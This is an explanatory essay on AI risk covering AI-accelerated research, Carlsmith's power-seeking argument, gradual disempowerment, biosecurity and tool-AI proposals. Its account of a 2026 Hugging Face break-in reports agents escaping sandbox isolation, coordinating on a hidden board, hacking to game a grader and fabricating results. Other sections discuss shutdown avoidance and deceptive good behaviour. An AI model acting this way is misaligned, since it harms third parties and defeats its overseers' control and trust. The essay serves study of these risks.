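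The August report was more cautious. According to Benzinga (2026), Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster, but didn't believe the research was moving twice as fast as it would without AI. It was less confident of this than before, because its models were reaching the top of the scale on its most concrete tests. In September it still reported no sustained doubling of research speed from AI, and it gave the speed-up as a factor of 1.5 or more in the technical documentation for Claude Opus 5.5.

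Some of the difference between these statements and METR's comes from newer data. The documentation for another model, Haiku 5.5, gave a figure of 1.7, and Infobae reports that METR's is higher because it includes models Anthropic hadn't released. Anthropic had finished training three of these between July and October. The two figures don't disagree by much, though, since 1.7 lies within METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

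The statements also differ in scope. METR's 1.9 compares current progress with past progress, whatever the cause, while Anthropic's statement was that AI hadn't caused a twofold acceleration. If AI accounts for 80% of the extra speed, AI alone makes progress about 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72 times as fast, so METR's central estimates are compatible with Anthropic's statement. METR nevertheless thought that the August report understated the overall acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

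Small differences matter here because Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy calls for stronger precautions if the pace of its AI progress doubles. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the company crosses this threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much, and if this is plausibly attributable to AI automating the research. Anthropic could therefore cross the threshold even if its September statement was right, because expected progress counts and AI need not be the only cause.

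In early November, Anthropic wrote in documents for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, concluded from METR's public report that Anthropic had already crossed it. Rodriguez reports that the company said the same in a later filing, based on the current pace and its expectations for its next models.

### How much faster the researchers work

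Cotra argues that AI must have sped up Anthropic's researchers far more than twofold. Overall progress comes from both larger training runs and better algorithms, and the training runs aren't growing any faster. If each used to contribute one unit of progress a year, algorithms must now contribute three to double the total. If algorithms used to supply two thirds of the progress, they must improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times, because some of the acceleration may not come from AI.

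Better algorithms require both labour and experiments. Cotra gives them equal weight, so progress is proportional to the square root of labour if the computing power for experiments stays fixed. Two to three times as much progress would then need four to nine times as much labour. She suggests that the labour multiple may now be about ten, because a year of faster progress has used up easy improvements.

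Cotra's figure is close to the 12-fold gain that Anthropic's staff report. But she calls her figure very uncertain, and METR gives the staff reports little weight, so the agreement may be a coincidence.

The amount of code Anthropic's employees write gives a lower estimate. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers produced eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as before, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues that it still implies that researchers' total output more than doubled, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. For example, if writing code accounts for a third of a researcher's output in a formula like Greenblatt's, writing eight times as much code doubles output (8^(1/3) = 2). Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions. AI often writes longer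 code than a person would, which would make the true gain smaller.

Tadepalli doubts that labour explains most of the acceleration. If AI makes researchers more productive, they have more ideas worth testing, and Anthropic has a strong incentive to give them more computing for experiments. Under Greenblatt's formula, tripling both labour and computing for experiments would triple progress, and the extra computing would account for 45% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. When Tadepalli allows for this growth in computing, AI's share of the acceleration falls below half.

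METR's finding about training compute doesn't by itself refute his argument, since a company can spend much more on experiments without making its main training runs grow faster. But his argument is based on Anthropic's incentives, and the figures that could confirm it are confidential. Tadepalli doesn't dismiss the acceleration itself. Rodriguez says he had earlier checked METR's result against public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but was convinced.

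If Tadepalli is right, AI is speeding up research only with the help of a growing supply of computers. The loop would then depend more on chips and electricity than METR's 80% figure suggests. As he notes, governments could slow it by restricting computing for research.

### Whether AI can choose the research

An agent that writes code and runs experiments may still be poor at deciding which experiments are worth running, an ability researchers call research taste. AI would be weak at this if its research skills were concentrated in the parts that a computer can check. In the statement that ETV Bharat reproduces, McCandlish says METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. Weak research taste could explain this.

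Anthropic says it is "genuinely unclear" whether current training methods could produce better taste, according to The Decoder. But the company points out that major new ideas, such as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, come years apart. Most progress in between consists of small improvements, which are easier to automate. People with good taste could therefore direct much more work.

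Taste would still limit the speedup if people had to choose every research direction. If choosing takes 10% of the time and AI does the other 90% instantly, research speeds up only tenfold, unless people learn to choose faster or AI makes some of the choices. Trying many ideas at once can partly substitute for choosing well, as the Anthropic researcher's remark suggests, but it uses more computing power.

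### What METR could not show about bottlenecks

METR looked for obstacles that could stop Anthropic's models from improving within the next 12 months. It examined algorithms, data, and compute for training and experiments, and saw no evidence of a significant bottleneck in any of them. It wasn't confident in this conclusion, because its understanding had changed several times as it received more detailed information. Anthropic refused a few of its data requests, and the interviews excluded particularly sensitive subjects. Mowshowitz adds that the company redacted METR's analysis of the bottlenecks, so other researchers can't check it for mistakes.

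Even if METR is right, its finding doesn't show that the loop sustains itself. A shortage of computing can hold back acceleration without halting progress, so progress could continue for a year while the speed-up stayed at a factor of two. To show that the loop sustains itself, METR would need to estimate r, or at least find that progress keeps accelerating when the supply of computing grows no faster than before. It mentions evidence that some growth rates have risen further recently, and warns that it may have given this too little weight. A year of scores from one company is too short a record to distinguish continuing acceleration from a single increase in pace.

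## From superior ability to existential threat

Even if AI research sped up until AI outperformed people at everything, people wouldn't necessarily be in danger. The chess program Stockfish plays far better than any person, but it does nothing to stop its user from closing it. The argument that superior AI would endanger humanity needs at least four more premises: the systems act as agents with goals, some of those goals differ from what people intended, pursuing the goals gives the systems a reason to gain power and avoid shutdown, and people fail to stop them.

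### Carlsmith's six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021), a philosopher, turned this reasoning into an argument with six premises and gave each a probability. He wrote the report for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk.

The argument is about AI systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They make and carry out plans based on a model of the world. The model is accurate enough for them to understand what they could achieve with power over people. Carlsmith calls these APS systems, for advanced, planning and strategically aware. They needn't be better than people at everything, so the argument could hold even if AI's abilities stay uneven.

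Each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true, and the last column multiplies the probabilities up to that point.

| Premise, by 2070 | Probability | All premises so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that wouldn't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
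| 4. Some systems in use seek power in unintended ways and do enormous damage, say over $1 trillion | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5%. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, without saying in the note which premises had changed. The first two figures are now the most outdated, because companies compete to sell agents that plan and act for hours. Treating both premises as certain and keeping his other figures gives 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, or about 10%. The remaining disagreement is therefore mostly about whether people can build such systems safely and control the ones that go wrong.

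He put little weight on the exact number. When he tried low and high estimates for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. He also pointed out that most people he discussed the subject with were already worried about it.

### The dispute over multiplying

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to warn about superintelligence, calls this kind of calculation the "multiple stage fallacy". He thinks splitting an event into many steps tends to make it look less likely than it is. Carlsmith discusses three ways this can happen.

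People may treat the premises as less connected than they are. Suppose controlling AI is equally likely to be hard or easy. If it is hard, premises 3, 4 and 5 each have an 80% chance of being true, and if it is easy, each has a 20% chance. Someone who looks at each premise separately will give it 50% and get 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%. The correct answer is the average of 0.8³ and 0.2³, which is 26%. To get 26% by multiplying, the forecaster has to raise premise 4 to 68% and premise 5 to 76%, because if the earlier premises are true, control is more likely to be hard. Few people can make that adjustment reliably in their heads.

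People also hesitate to call anything nearly certain, which can make a true claim look unlikely when it is split into steps. Ten steps at 90% each multiply to only 35%. And a catastrophe could happen even if one of the premises were false, for example if someone built a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. Carlsmith accepts that this makes his figure a lower bound and would add a percentage point or two for it.

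He defends using six premises by saying that a shorter argument can hide steps that all have to be true. He rewrote the argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He admits this is a weak check, because he was already used to thinking in terms of the original six. The figures are more useful for locating a disagreement than for settling it, since two people who arrive at 1% and 40% can find out which premise they disagree on.

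### How a system could get the wrong goals

In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal, which he called the orthogonality thesis. If he is right, a sufficiently intelligent machine wouldn't necessarily work out what is right and do it. Carlsmith gives the example of a program designed to lose at chess. Making it more intelligent would make it more skilful at losing, but wouldn't lead it to conclude that winning is better.

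The orthogonality thesis is only about what is possible. Carlsmith notes that intelligence and particular goals could still be strongly correlated in practice, and developers train their models on human writing, which is full of human values. The thesis therefore removes one reason to expect intelligent machines to be safe, but it doesn't show that dangerous goals are likely.

Training can produce unintended goals in at least two ways. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) gives examples of both. First, developers may reward the wrong thing. In one simulation, researchers rewarded an agent for reducing the number of dry tomatoes it could see, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. Second, even when the reward is right, the agent may learn a goal that matches it only during training. An agent that had learned to open chests with keys kept collecting keys and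 ignored the chests when researchers placed it where keys were plentiful.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the strongest version of the argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), claiming that everyone on Earth will die if anyone builds superintelligence with methods like today's. Training selects for behaviour that scores well, and many different goals could produce the same behaviour. They compare this with evolution, which favoured people who passed on their genes. It gave people a taste for sugar, and they went on to invent sweeteners with no calories. No one could have predicted those sweeteners from the fact that evolution rewarded passing on genes.

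They add that developers get only one real attempt. Engineers usually learn from failures, but if a system killed everyone, nobody would be left to learn from the failure. Tests on weaker systems may not help, because the behavior of a system that can't take over doesn't show whether it would if it could.

The comparison with evolution leaves out developers' ability to test a model, look for bad behaviour and train it again. Evolution had no plan and couldn't examine its results. Carlsmith makes a similar point about the claim that people should fear AI as chimpanzees should have feared humans, noting that chimpanzees had no say in how humans developed. But he doesn't find the evolutionary comparison reassuring, because developers still can't directly choose or inspect what a model pursues.

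Thorstad's main objection is that misalignment must be severe to cause a catastrophe. A system that gave slightly too much weight to whether people drank green tea would be misaligned but harmless. A catastrophic system must give far too little weight to people losing power, or so much weight to something else that it outweighs their loss of power. Thorstad thinks that the known examples of misalignment are far less severe than this and mostly involve very simple systems.

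Thorstad tested a well-known worry of the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who imagined telling a superintelligent system to cure cancer as fast as possible, only for it to give everyone tumours so that it could run more trials. When Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether it would do this, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is good evidence that language models don't take instructions as literally as the systems in older thought experiments. It is weaker evidence about what a model would do after hours of work on a task it couldn't complete honestly, which is closer to what happened in July 2026.

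Yudkowsky and Soares's argument requires nearly every mismatch between what developers intend and what training produces to end in disaster, and they haven't shown that. Thorstad's examples don't show that mismatches will stay small in more capable systems, either. Carlsmith's 40% probability for premise 3 reflects this uncertainty better than the confidence of either side.

### Why an AI might seek power

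Bostrom's second thesis, instrumental convergence, is that some intermediate goals help with almost any final goal. More money would help someone build either a hospital or a casino. Similarly, a machine is more likely to achieve almost any goal if it keeps running and has more resources.

LeCun objects that intelligence doesn't bring a wish to dominate. In a 2019 article for *Scientific American*, he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that this wish comes from evolution, which shaped people and other social animals to compete for status and survival. AI didn't evolve that way, so it needn't have the wish. Russell replies that a robot sent to fetch coffee has a reason to prevent anyone from switching it off, because it can't fetch the coffee once it is off. The robot needs only a goal and enough understanding to see what would get in the way, so it can have this reason without a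 survival instinct.

LeCun is right that ability and ambition are separate, but the argument from instrumental convergence doesn't assume they are linked. His better answer is to build guardrails into the objectives of AI systems, so that they reject harmful plans whatever their task. That might work, but developers would have to specify the guardrails well enough to cover situations nobody had thought of. The disagreement is then about how hard alignment is, which is the subject of Carlsmith's third premise.

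Thorstad raises a different problem, which is that three claims are easily confused:

- Power would help agents achieve a wide range of goals.
- A wide range of agents will probably seek power.
- They will probably seek so much of it that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control.

The first claim is plausible, but it doesn't imply the second, let alone the third. Thorstad would find more money useful, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. An AI with several goals might likewise find power useful and still refuse to harm people to get it.

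#### Counting possible goals

Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to formalize the argument in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). In a simplified version, a robot can shut down, or keep running and settle in one of nine other states. If each of the ten states is equally likely to be the one it values most, there is a 90% chance that it prefers to keep running. The actual theorem, which doesn't assume equal chances, covers every way of rearranging any given set of values among the states. Across those arrangements, choices that keep more options open are best at least as often as the alternatives.

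Thorstad replies with a thought experiment he calls Dreamland. In it, engineers replace the shutdown state with 91 connected states, where the robot does nothing but count sheep and can never leave. Dreamland now contains 91 of the 100 possible final states, so by the same reasoning 91% of robots would choose to go there. If counting states predicted behaviour, engineers could make AI safe with this trick. But a sensible robot would presumably see that the sheep-counting states are much alike, and if so, we can infer little about shutdown from the number of states either.

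He also denies that a trained system is like a random draw from all possible values. If someone would rather help an old woman across the road than rob her, their upbringing made those values likely, so they aren't just a matter of luck. Training could also make good values likely in an AI, even if it does so imperfectly.

These objections work well against any argument for AI power-seeking that leaves out how developers train AI. They work less well against Carlsmith, whose fourth premise requires only that some systems in use seek power in a very damaging way, whereas Thorstad's third claim is about a wide range of agents. If thousands of companies run AI agents, a few that seek power could be dangerous even if most do not, provided that those few are capable enough and nobody stops them.

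### Whether people could stop it

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish capability, what a system can do, from power, what it is in a position to do. A brilliant adviser who can't sign cheques or give orders is very capable but has little power. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they argue that people can keep control of AI without technical breakthroughs or drastic laws. The methods they propose, mostly familiar from other industries, include audits, monitoring, automatic cut-offs and giving each system only the access it needs.

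They also doubt that a badly misaligned system would ever get much power. A company wouldn't let an AI run its factories until the AI had done well at smaller jobs. If the system took literally an order to make as many paperclips as possible, it would cause an expensive mess in a minor role, and the company wouldn't give it a bigger one.

A system that plans ahead might behave well for as long as misbehaving would get it caught. Carlsmith points out that this could continue long after developers release the system, until it had an opportunity to misbehave. A good record would then be poor evidence of good goals. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem developers can work on. But developers can only fix deception they can detect, and they can't yet read a model's goals from its weights.

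Competition is another difficulty, because careful companies may lose customers to careless ones if controls make their systems slower or less capable. Carlsmith expects some developers to use risky systems anyway and others to feel pressure to follow. Even if ordinary controls are good enough, they could fail because somebody didn't apply them.

#### Dependence on people

AI depends on people to keep it running. People run the multibillion-dollar factories that make its chips, maintain the power stations, and replace broken machines. A system that wiped out humanity today would soon stop working.

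This makes a sudden takeover much less plausible for now, but it gives less protection than it seems to. Carlsmith lists ways an AI could get people to work for it, including paying, persuading and threatening them. It could earn the money by selling useful services, so it might gain much of its power peacefully and even with public support. It could also wait, because companies have strong reasons to automate factories and power grids, and the more they do so, the less an AI would need people. An AI's dependence on people helps only if they notice the problem and are willing to switch off systems their economy relies on.

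People have held back dangerous technologies before. Carlsmith cites the cutbacks in nuclear power after serious accidents, and human cloning, which people have avoided mainly for ethical reasons. He assigns premise 5 a probability of only 40%, partly because he expects AI failures to get worse gradually, which would give governments and companies a chance to respond. They will have less time to respond if AI speeds up its own development.

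### The Hugging Face break-in

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI tested agents on cybersecurity problems. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they escaped these restrictions and set up a shared message board. The Indian Express' *Why Hugging Face hack should make you worry more about AI* reports that more than 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages there. In July, about 700 of them helped break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for developers.

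OpenAI invited three outside researchers to investigate. Two came from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, and they spent six days at OpenAI, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR judged that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the scoring worked, whereas early accounts had said they were trying to get the answers to their tests. The agents had already found a way to cheat and expected an automated grader to notice.

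Social Europe's *The Hugging Face Incident and the Future of Work* adds that 30% to 40% of the test problems were impossible to solve as instructed. It also explains that the grader the agents were trying to fool didn't exist, and that their answers would have received full marks without the break-in.

#### Were the agents misaligned?

Social Europe describes the episode as "obedience, not rebellion". On this reading, the agents had no goals of their own and broke the rules only to complete a task people had given them. The essay defines agency as the capacity to originate goals, and suggests testing for it by whether a system can refuse a task because of its own values. But it also reports that a minority of the agents refused, saying the attack was unethical and outside their task. A defender of the essay's view could reply that those values came from training, though people's values also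 come from their upbringing.

Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*, written before METR's report, accepts that the agents were in a sense doing what they had been told, but argues that misalignment was always going to happen this way. The machine in the paperclip story was also following an instruction. This reading fits the argument better, because Carlsmith's premises require an AI to pursue some goal in ways people didn't intend and would have forbidden, as the agents did, but not to invent its own final goal.

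#### Which premises the incident supports

The incident is strong evidence that current systems can act as agents in the relevant sense. Hundreds of them divided up the work and kept at it for days, without anyone telling them to. It also shows that an ordinary task can lead to limited power-seeking, since the agents took control of computers as a means to another end. In July another group gained administrator-level access to some of OpenAI's machines.

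One agent questioned in its reasoning whether the plan was "ethical and in scope for my task". Most of the agents that raised such doubts went ahead anyway. This weakens Thorstad's reassurance about moral understanding, because a model can evidently answer an ethical question correctly and then not act on the answer.

The evidence on self-preservation is mixed. Some agents ended their own runs to provide information that would help the others, the opposite of what a survival instinct would produce. This fits LeCun's claim that AI needn't share animals' drives, but it is also compatible with instrumental convergence, under which an agent keeps itself running only if that serves its goal. Avoiding shutdown may therefore be the wrong thing to look for in a large group of identical agents, since any of them can finish what another began.

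The agents were pursuing a test score, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that they sought lasting control over people. Nobody died, and OpenAI eventually contained them. Astral Codex Ten acknowledges that the conditions were unusual: the test was about hacking, OpenAI had turned off some of the usual safeguards, and the test environment may have been badly set up. Narayanan and Kapoor could reasonably call this a failure to apply ordinary controls properly. But OpenAI, one of the world's leading AI companies, had every reason to get the controls right, and Social Europe reports that it discovered what was happening only after more than two months, and largely by accident.

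The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had already documented 44 incidents by May in which agents at major developers deliberately acted against their users' intentions, for example by making up results or covering their tracks. The Indian Express' *How 'rogue' AI agents became a 'warning shot' about humans losing control* reports that OpenAI disclosed six more cases of unexpected or worrying behaviour in September. The behaviour therefore occurs at several companies, but how common it is remains unknown because nobody has published the number of runs in which nothing went wrong.

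Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, went further, and Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) quotes her saying that, compared with the incidents of six months earlier, this one felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". This percentage is hard to interpret because there is no agreed scale. The agents had got past several obstacles that people once thought would hold, including isolation from the internet and from one another. But they hadn't faced determined opposition from people who knew what they were doing, and they had no way of keeping the machines running without human help. Those obstacles may be much harder to overcome.

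#### Limits of the investigation

The researchers depended on OpenAI for access. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that the company set the terms and limited the investigation to the week of the attack. METR's report gives a longer period, from 26 June to 13 July, but both periods leave out the first weeks, when the agents began communicating. OpenAI's report covers the full two months, but in less detail.

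The three investigators had far more material than they could read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. METR's chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, said that the AI analysis was often "very credulous" about the agents' explanations of their own behaviour. Mother Jones reports that the investigators didn't notice the model lying but weren't confident they would have caught it. The conclusion about motive is therefore less certain than the fact of the break-in. If people increasingly need AI to find out what AI has done, the fourth premise, that they fail to stop it, also becomes somewhat more plausible.

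### Losing control without a revolt

Humanity could also lose control without any AI system seeking power. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they need people to function. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI could fill all these roles better and more cheaply, institutions would have less reason to care what happened to people.

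People influence institutions explicitly by voting and boycotting. Kulveit and colleagues think people overlook the implicit influence they have through earning and spending money, because it has never been absent. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the American economy, and about 60% of its income has gone to labour for over a century. Anyone with a job can buy coffee, and farmers, shippers and baristas supply it because customers have money to spend. If wages stopped being people's main source of money, as could happen under full automation, businesses would have less reason to produce what people want.

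Each step could be sensible for whoever takes it. A firm that insists on human approval for every decision will lose to a faster one that lets AI decide. Young people who expect AI to take over a profession won't train for it, which leaves the profession short of skilled people and more dependent on AI. A state that gets most of its revenue from taxing AI companies has less need to keep its citizens content. Those companies can use their wealth to push laws and public opinion towards more automation.

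Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people live comfortably on investments or state payments but lose their influence over the economy. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs in a rich economy because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. Absolute disempowerment would be an existential threat if it were permanent. Relative disempowerment is harder to judge, since many people might accept comfort without influence. But they would have no way to demand that comfort if the people or machines in charge stopped providing it.

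Aligning individual AI systems wouldn't be enough to prevent this, because owners' competing requests could still displace people even if every system did exactly what its owner asked. Unlike Carlsmith's argument, this one also depends on AI replacing human workers. If the complement view is right and AI keeps raising the value of human work, institutions will go on needing people and gradual disempowerment won't get past its first step.

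In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues that Kulveit and colleagues describe a society that slides towards disaster without serious opposition. Their feedback loops all make matters worse, and he thinks they leave out those that would slow the process, such as protest, new laws and open conflict. People also react to what they expect. A rumour that a bank is failing can bring down even a sound bank, because customers rush to withdraw their money. Similarly, fear of losing their livelihoods could lead people to revolt long before AI was able to replace them. Jedlička calls such a break in social life, caused by the expectation of powerful AI, a "social singularity".

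Kulveit and colleagues do consider whether people would notice and organise. They argue that the usual means of resistance would weaken together, since people might turn to the state to protect their jobs just as AI companies were gaining influence over it. Jedlička is right that this isn't inevitable, and the history of labour movements supports him. But strikes worked because employers needed the strikers. If AI can do the strikers' jobs, a strike does the employer little harm, so resistance is most likely to succeed while people are still hard to replace. Resistance might also turn violent or put someone worse in charge, and Jedlička doesn't claim that the conflicts he expects would end well.

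## Dangerous narrow systems and safe general ones

The arguments about losing control mostly concern AI with broad abilities, but a narrow system can also be very dangerous if it designs diseases. AI that stayed limited to certain tasks could therefore still threaten humanity, so the complement view is not necessarily reassuring. Even a general system that knows about every subject might be fairly safe if it only answered questions.

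### Specialised tools for biology

Biological design tools learn from known DNA or protein sequences and propose new ones, much as chatbots learn from text and write more of it. People can use the same tool to look for a better vaccine or a more harmful virus.

In September 2025 scientists at Stanford University and the Arc Institute reported that they had used AI models to design complete virus genomes, some of which worked. These viruses infect only bacteria, and the models' developers had left viruses that infect people, animals and plants out of the training data. More worryingly, employees of a small American drug company reported in 2022 that they had set their software, which normally avoided toxic molecules, to look for them instead. Within six hours it listed about 40,000, including known chemical weapons. The company made none of them. The software was very narrow, and the intent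 to find toxic molecules came entirely from its users.

Someone with a design for a weapon still has to make it in a laboratory, which takes practical skill. General chatbots might help novices do this. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether they do in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to two groups. Both groups could use the internet, and one could also use the leading mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the filters that screen for dangerous requests. For eight weeks, participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. Staff judged the results without knowing who had used AI.

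Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). That difference could easily be due to chance. The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five tasks. None of those differences was statistically significant either, though one became significant when the researchers counted only people who had attended nearly every session. In a later analysis that pooled the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI raised the success rate on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get further before they failed.

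The trial can't rule out a substantial effect. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish the core tasks. They calculate that, with so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The trial also left out obtaining materials, setting up a laboratory and combining the tasks into one project, all of which would make a real attempt harder. But AI models have improved a great deal since, and users may have learned to use them more effectively.

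Both groups said YouTube helped them most, perhaps because manual skills are easier to learn by watching than by reading. Novices may also lack experts' ability to tell when a chatbot's answer is wrong. Experts are the people most likely to benefit from specialised design tools, which the trial didn't test. The trial is therefore better evidence about how much amateurs' lack of practical skill protects us than about what a trained biologist could do with a narrow system.

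### Cyberattacks and military decisions

Software can do enormous damage without being intelligent. In 2017 Russian military hackers attacked Ukraine with NotPetya, a program that spread by itself and destroyed data. It reached companies around the world and caused damage the US government estimated at $10 billion.

AI had apparently done little to change cyberattacks by the start of 2026. The Federation of American Scientists' *January 2026 AI Cyber Global Risk* (2026) reports that experts who met that month broadly agreed that attackers' use of AI was "incremental, not transformative". Criminals and states still relied mainly on deceptive emails, stolen passwords and known software flaws, because these methods still worked. The experts expected AI to help defenders find and fix flaws, and to help attackers deceive people.

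This is no longer a good guide to what AI can do, because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face six months later. But those agents ran on general models. Training a model to program well also makes it better at finding flaws in programs, so the most serious cyber capability may now come from general systems.

A military system that does one simple job can still cause a catastrophe if people connect it to the wrong systems. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that five American missiles were on their way. It had mistaken sunlight on clouds for launches. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, decided that a real attack would involve far more missiles and reported a malfunction. If the system had been able to order a response itself, the false alarm might have started a nuclear war.

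Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, concluded in November 2025 that AI is unlikely to trigger a major war directly. They reasoned that leaders usually try to manage crises, nuclear weapons deter aggression, and people oversee the decisions. Petrov's case supports their conclusion, but it also shows how much can depend on one person's willingness to doubt a machine. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern Branwen sees signs that work pressure is leading the people who supervise American military drones to approve decisions without real scrutiny.

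### Could a narrow system threaten everyone?

Michael Vermeer, a scientist at RAND, describes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* how his team looked for ways AI could cause human extinction. They concluded that even a full nuclear war would leave survivors. They considered an engineered pandemic a more plausible threat, but a disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000, and a few thousand could revive the species.

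The team concluded that none of its extinction scenarios could happen by accident. An AI would have to aim at extinction, control the necessary physical systems, persuade people to help while hiding its purpose, and keep going after society collapsed. A narrow design tool can do none of this. A malicious person could choose the goal and hide it, but would struggle to continue without the society they were destroying. So a narrow system is very unlikely to cause extinction unless someone intends it to, and even then it would be difficult.

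However, a threat can be existential without causing extinction. If a war or pandemic killed most people and the survivors never rebuilt, humanity would still have lost its future. Vermeer's team didn't count such cases, but an accident with a narrow system could start that kind of war. Gradual disempowerment doesn't require a general system either. Thousands of narrow systems, each taking over one job, could displace people as thoroughly as one general system.

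Business Today's September 2026 summary of an *MIT Technology Review* analysis reports a similar split among contributors. One saw no realistic way for present-day AI to kill everyone, while another was more cautious because some dangers once dismissed had become plausible. They agreed that AI can already help people kill on a smaller scale, through drones or attacks on hospitals, and that this doesn't require superintelligence.

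### Tool AI

Carlsmith's argument requires systems that know things, plan and act. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested building systems that don't act. His example was Google Maps, which plans routes far better than he can. It scores possible routes and displays the best one, and the driver decides whether to follow it.

*Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces his comparison of two kinds of program, agents and tools. Both calculate which action would score highest on some measure, given a fixed set of data. An agent then carries out the action, while a tool displays it with its likely consequences and some alternatives. Karnofsky thought programmers could separate the calculation from the action in nearly all existing software, and probably in an AGI too. He saw no reason to expect a tool to deceive its user, because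 it would be programmed only to calculate and display results, not to bring anything about.

Displaying the result is difficult because a useful tool has to leave out most of its reasoning. A chess engine, for example, might have to show billions of positions to justify a move completely. Branwen cites the researcher Stuart Armstrong's objection that a summary might omit a drawback that matters to people, or make the plan look as attractive as possible. This could happen without any intent to deceive if training rewarded summaries that people liked. Users who have stopped checking a reliable tool would probably miss such an omission.

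### Comprehensive AI services

Drexler (2019) argues in *Reframing Superintelligence* that AI could do every task without any one system doing them all. He calls this comprehensive AI services. Each service performs a bounded task, such as translating a document, and then stops. One service develops new services, so the collection can grow to cover whatever people want done.

A bounded task can require broad knowledge. To translate every sentence well, a system might need to know more chemistry, history and psychology than any person. But Drexler expects that training it for quality and efficiency would direct all this knowledge to translation, because making long-term plans wouldn't improve its translations.

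He uses Bostrom's orthogonality thesis to argue against the idea that almost any intelligent system will seek power. If an intelligent system can have almost any goal, it can also have a small one that ends when the task does. For example, a system that only has to finish a page in the next ten seconds gains nothing from having more money next week.

Drexler also argues that recursive improvement does not require a machine that rewrites itself. AI research consists of tasks, so if AI can gradually automate all human tasks, it can automate AI research too. One system might propose a training method, another test it and a third compare the results. Progress could then speed up greatly while each system stayed fixed and people decided which products to build.

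The difficulty arises when people connect the services. Suppose one program breaks a client's project into tasks, sends each to a suitable service and continues until the project is finished. The whole system then pursues a goal over many steps, even though each part is bounded. Drexler says that preventing such agent-like behaviour needs further study, and that the services could also help people build dangerous agents or commit crimes. The services would not protect anyone's job either, since by definition they could do every job.

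### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun and Hinton, wants to build a general system that explains the world without trying to change it. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) call it Scientist AI in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. One part would generate theories to explain the data, and another would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities.

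For example, suppose the system assigns a 70% probability to one theory about a new drug and 30% to a rival theory. The first predicts serious side effects in 1% of patients, the second in 20%. The system would output 0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 20%, or 6.7%. If it used only the more likely theory, it would output 1% and leave out a risk that a doctor needs to know about.

Even a system that only makes predictions can influence events. An election forecast may change how people vote, so a system rewarded for accuracy might learn to make self-fulfilling forecasts. To prevent this, Bengio and colleagues would use a fixed training objective that doesn't depend on the system's effects on the real world. They would also ask the system about an imagined world in which it doesn't exist or has no influence.

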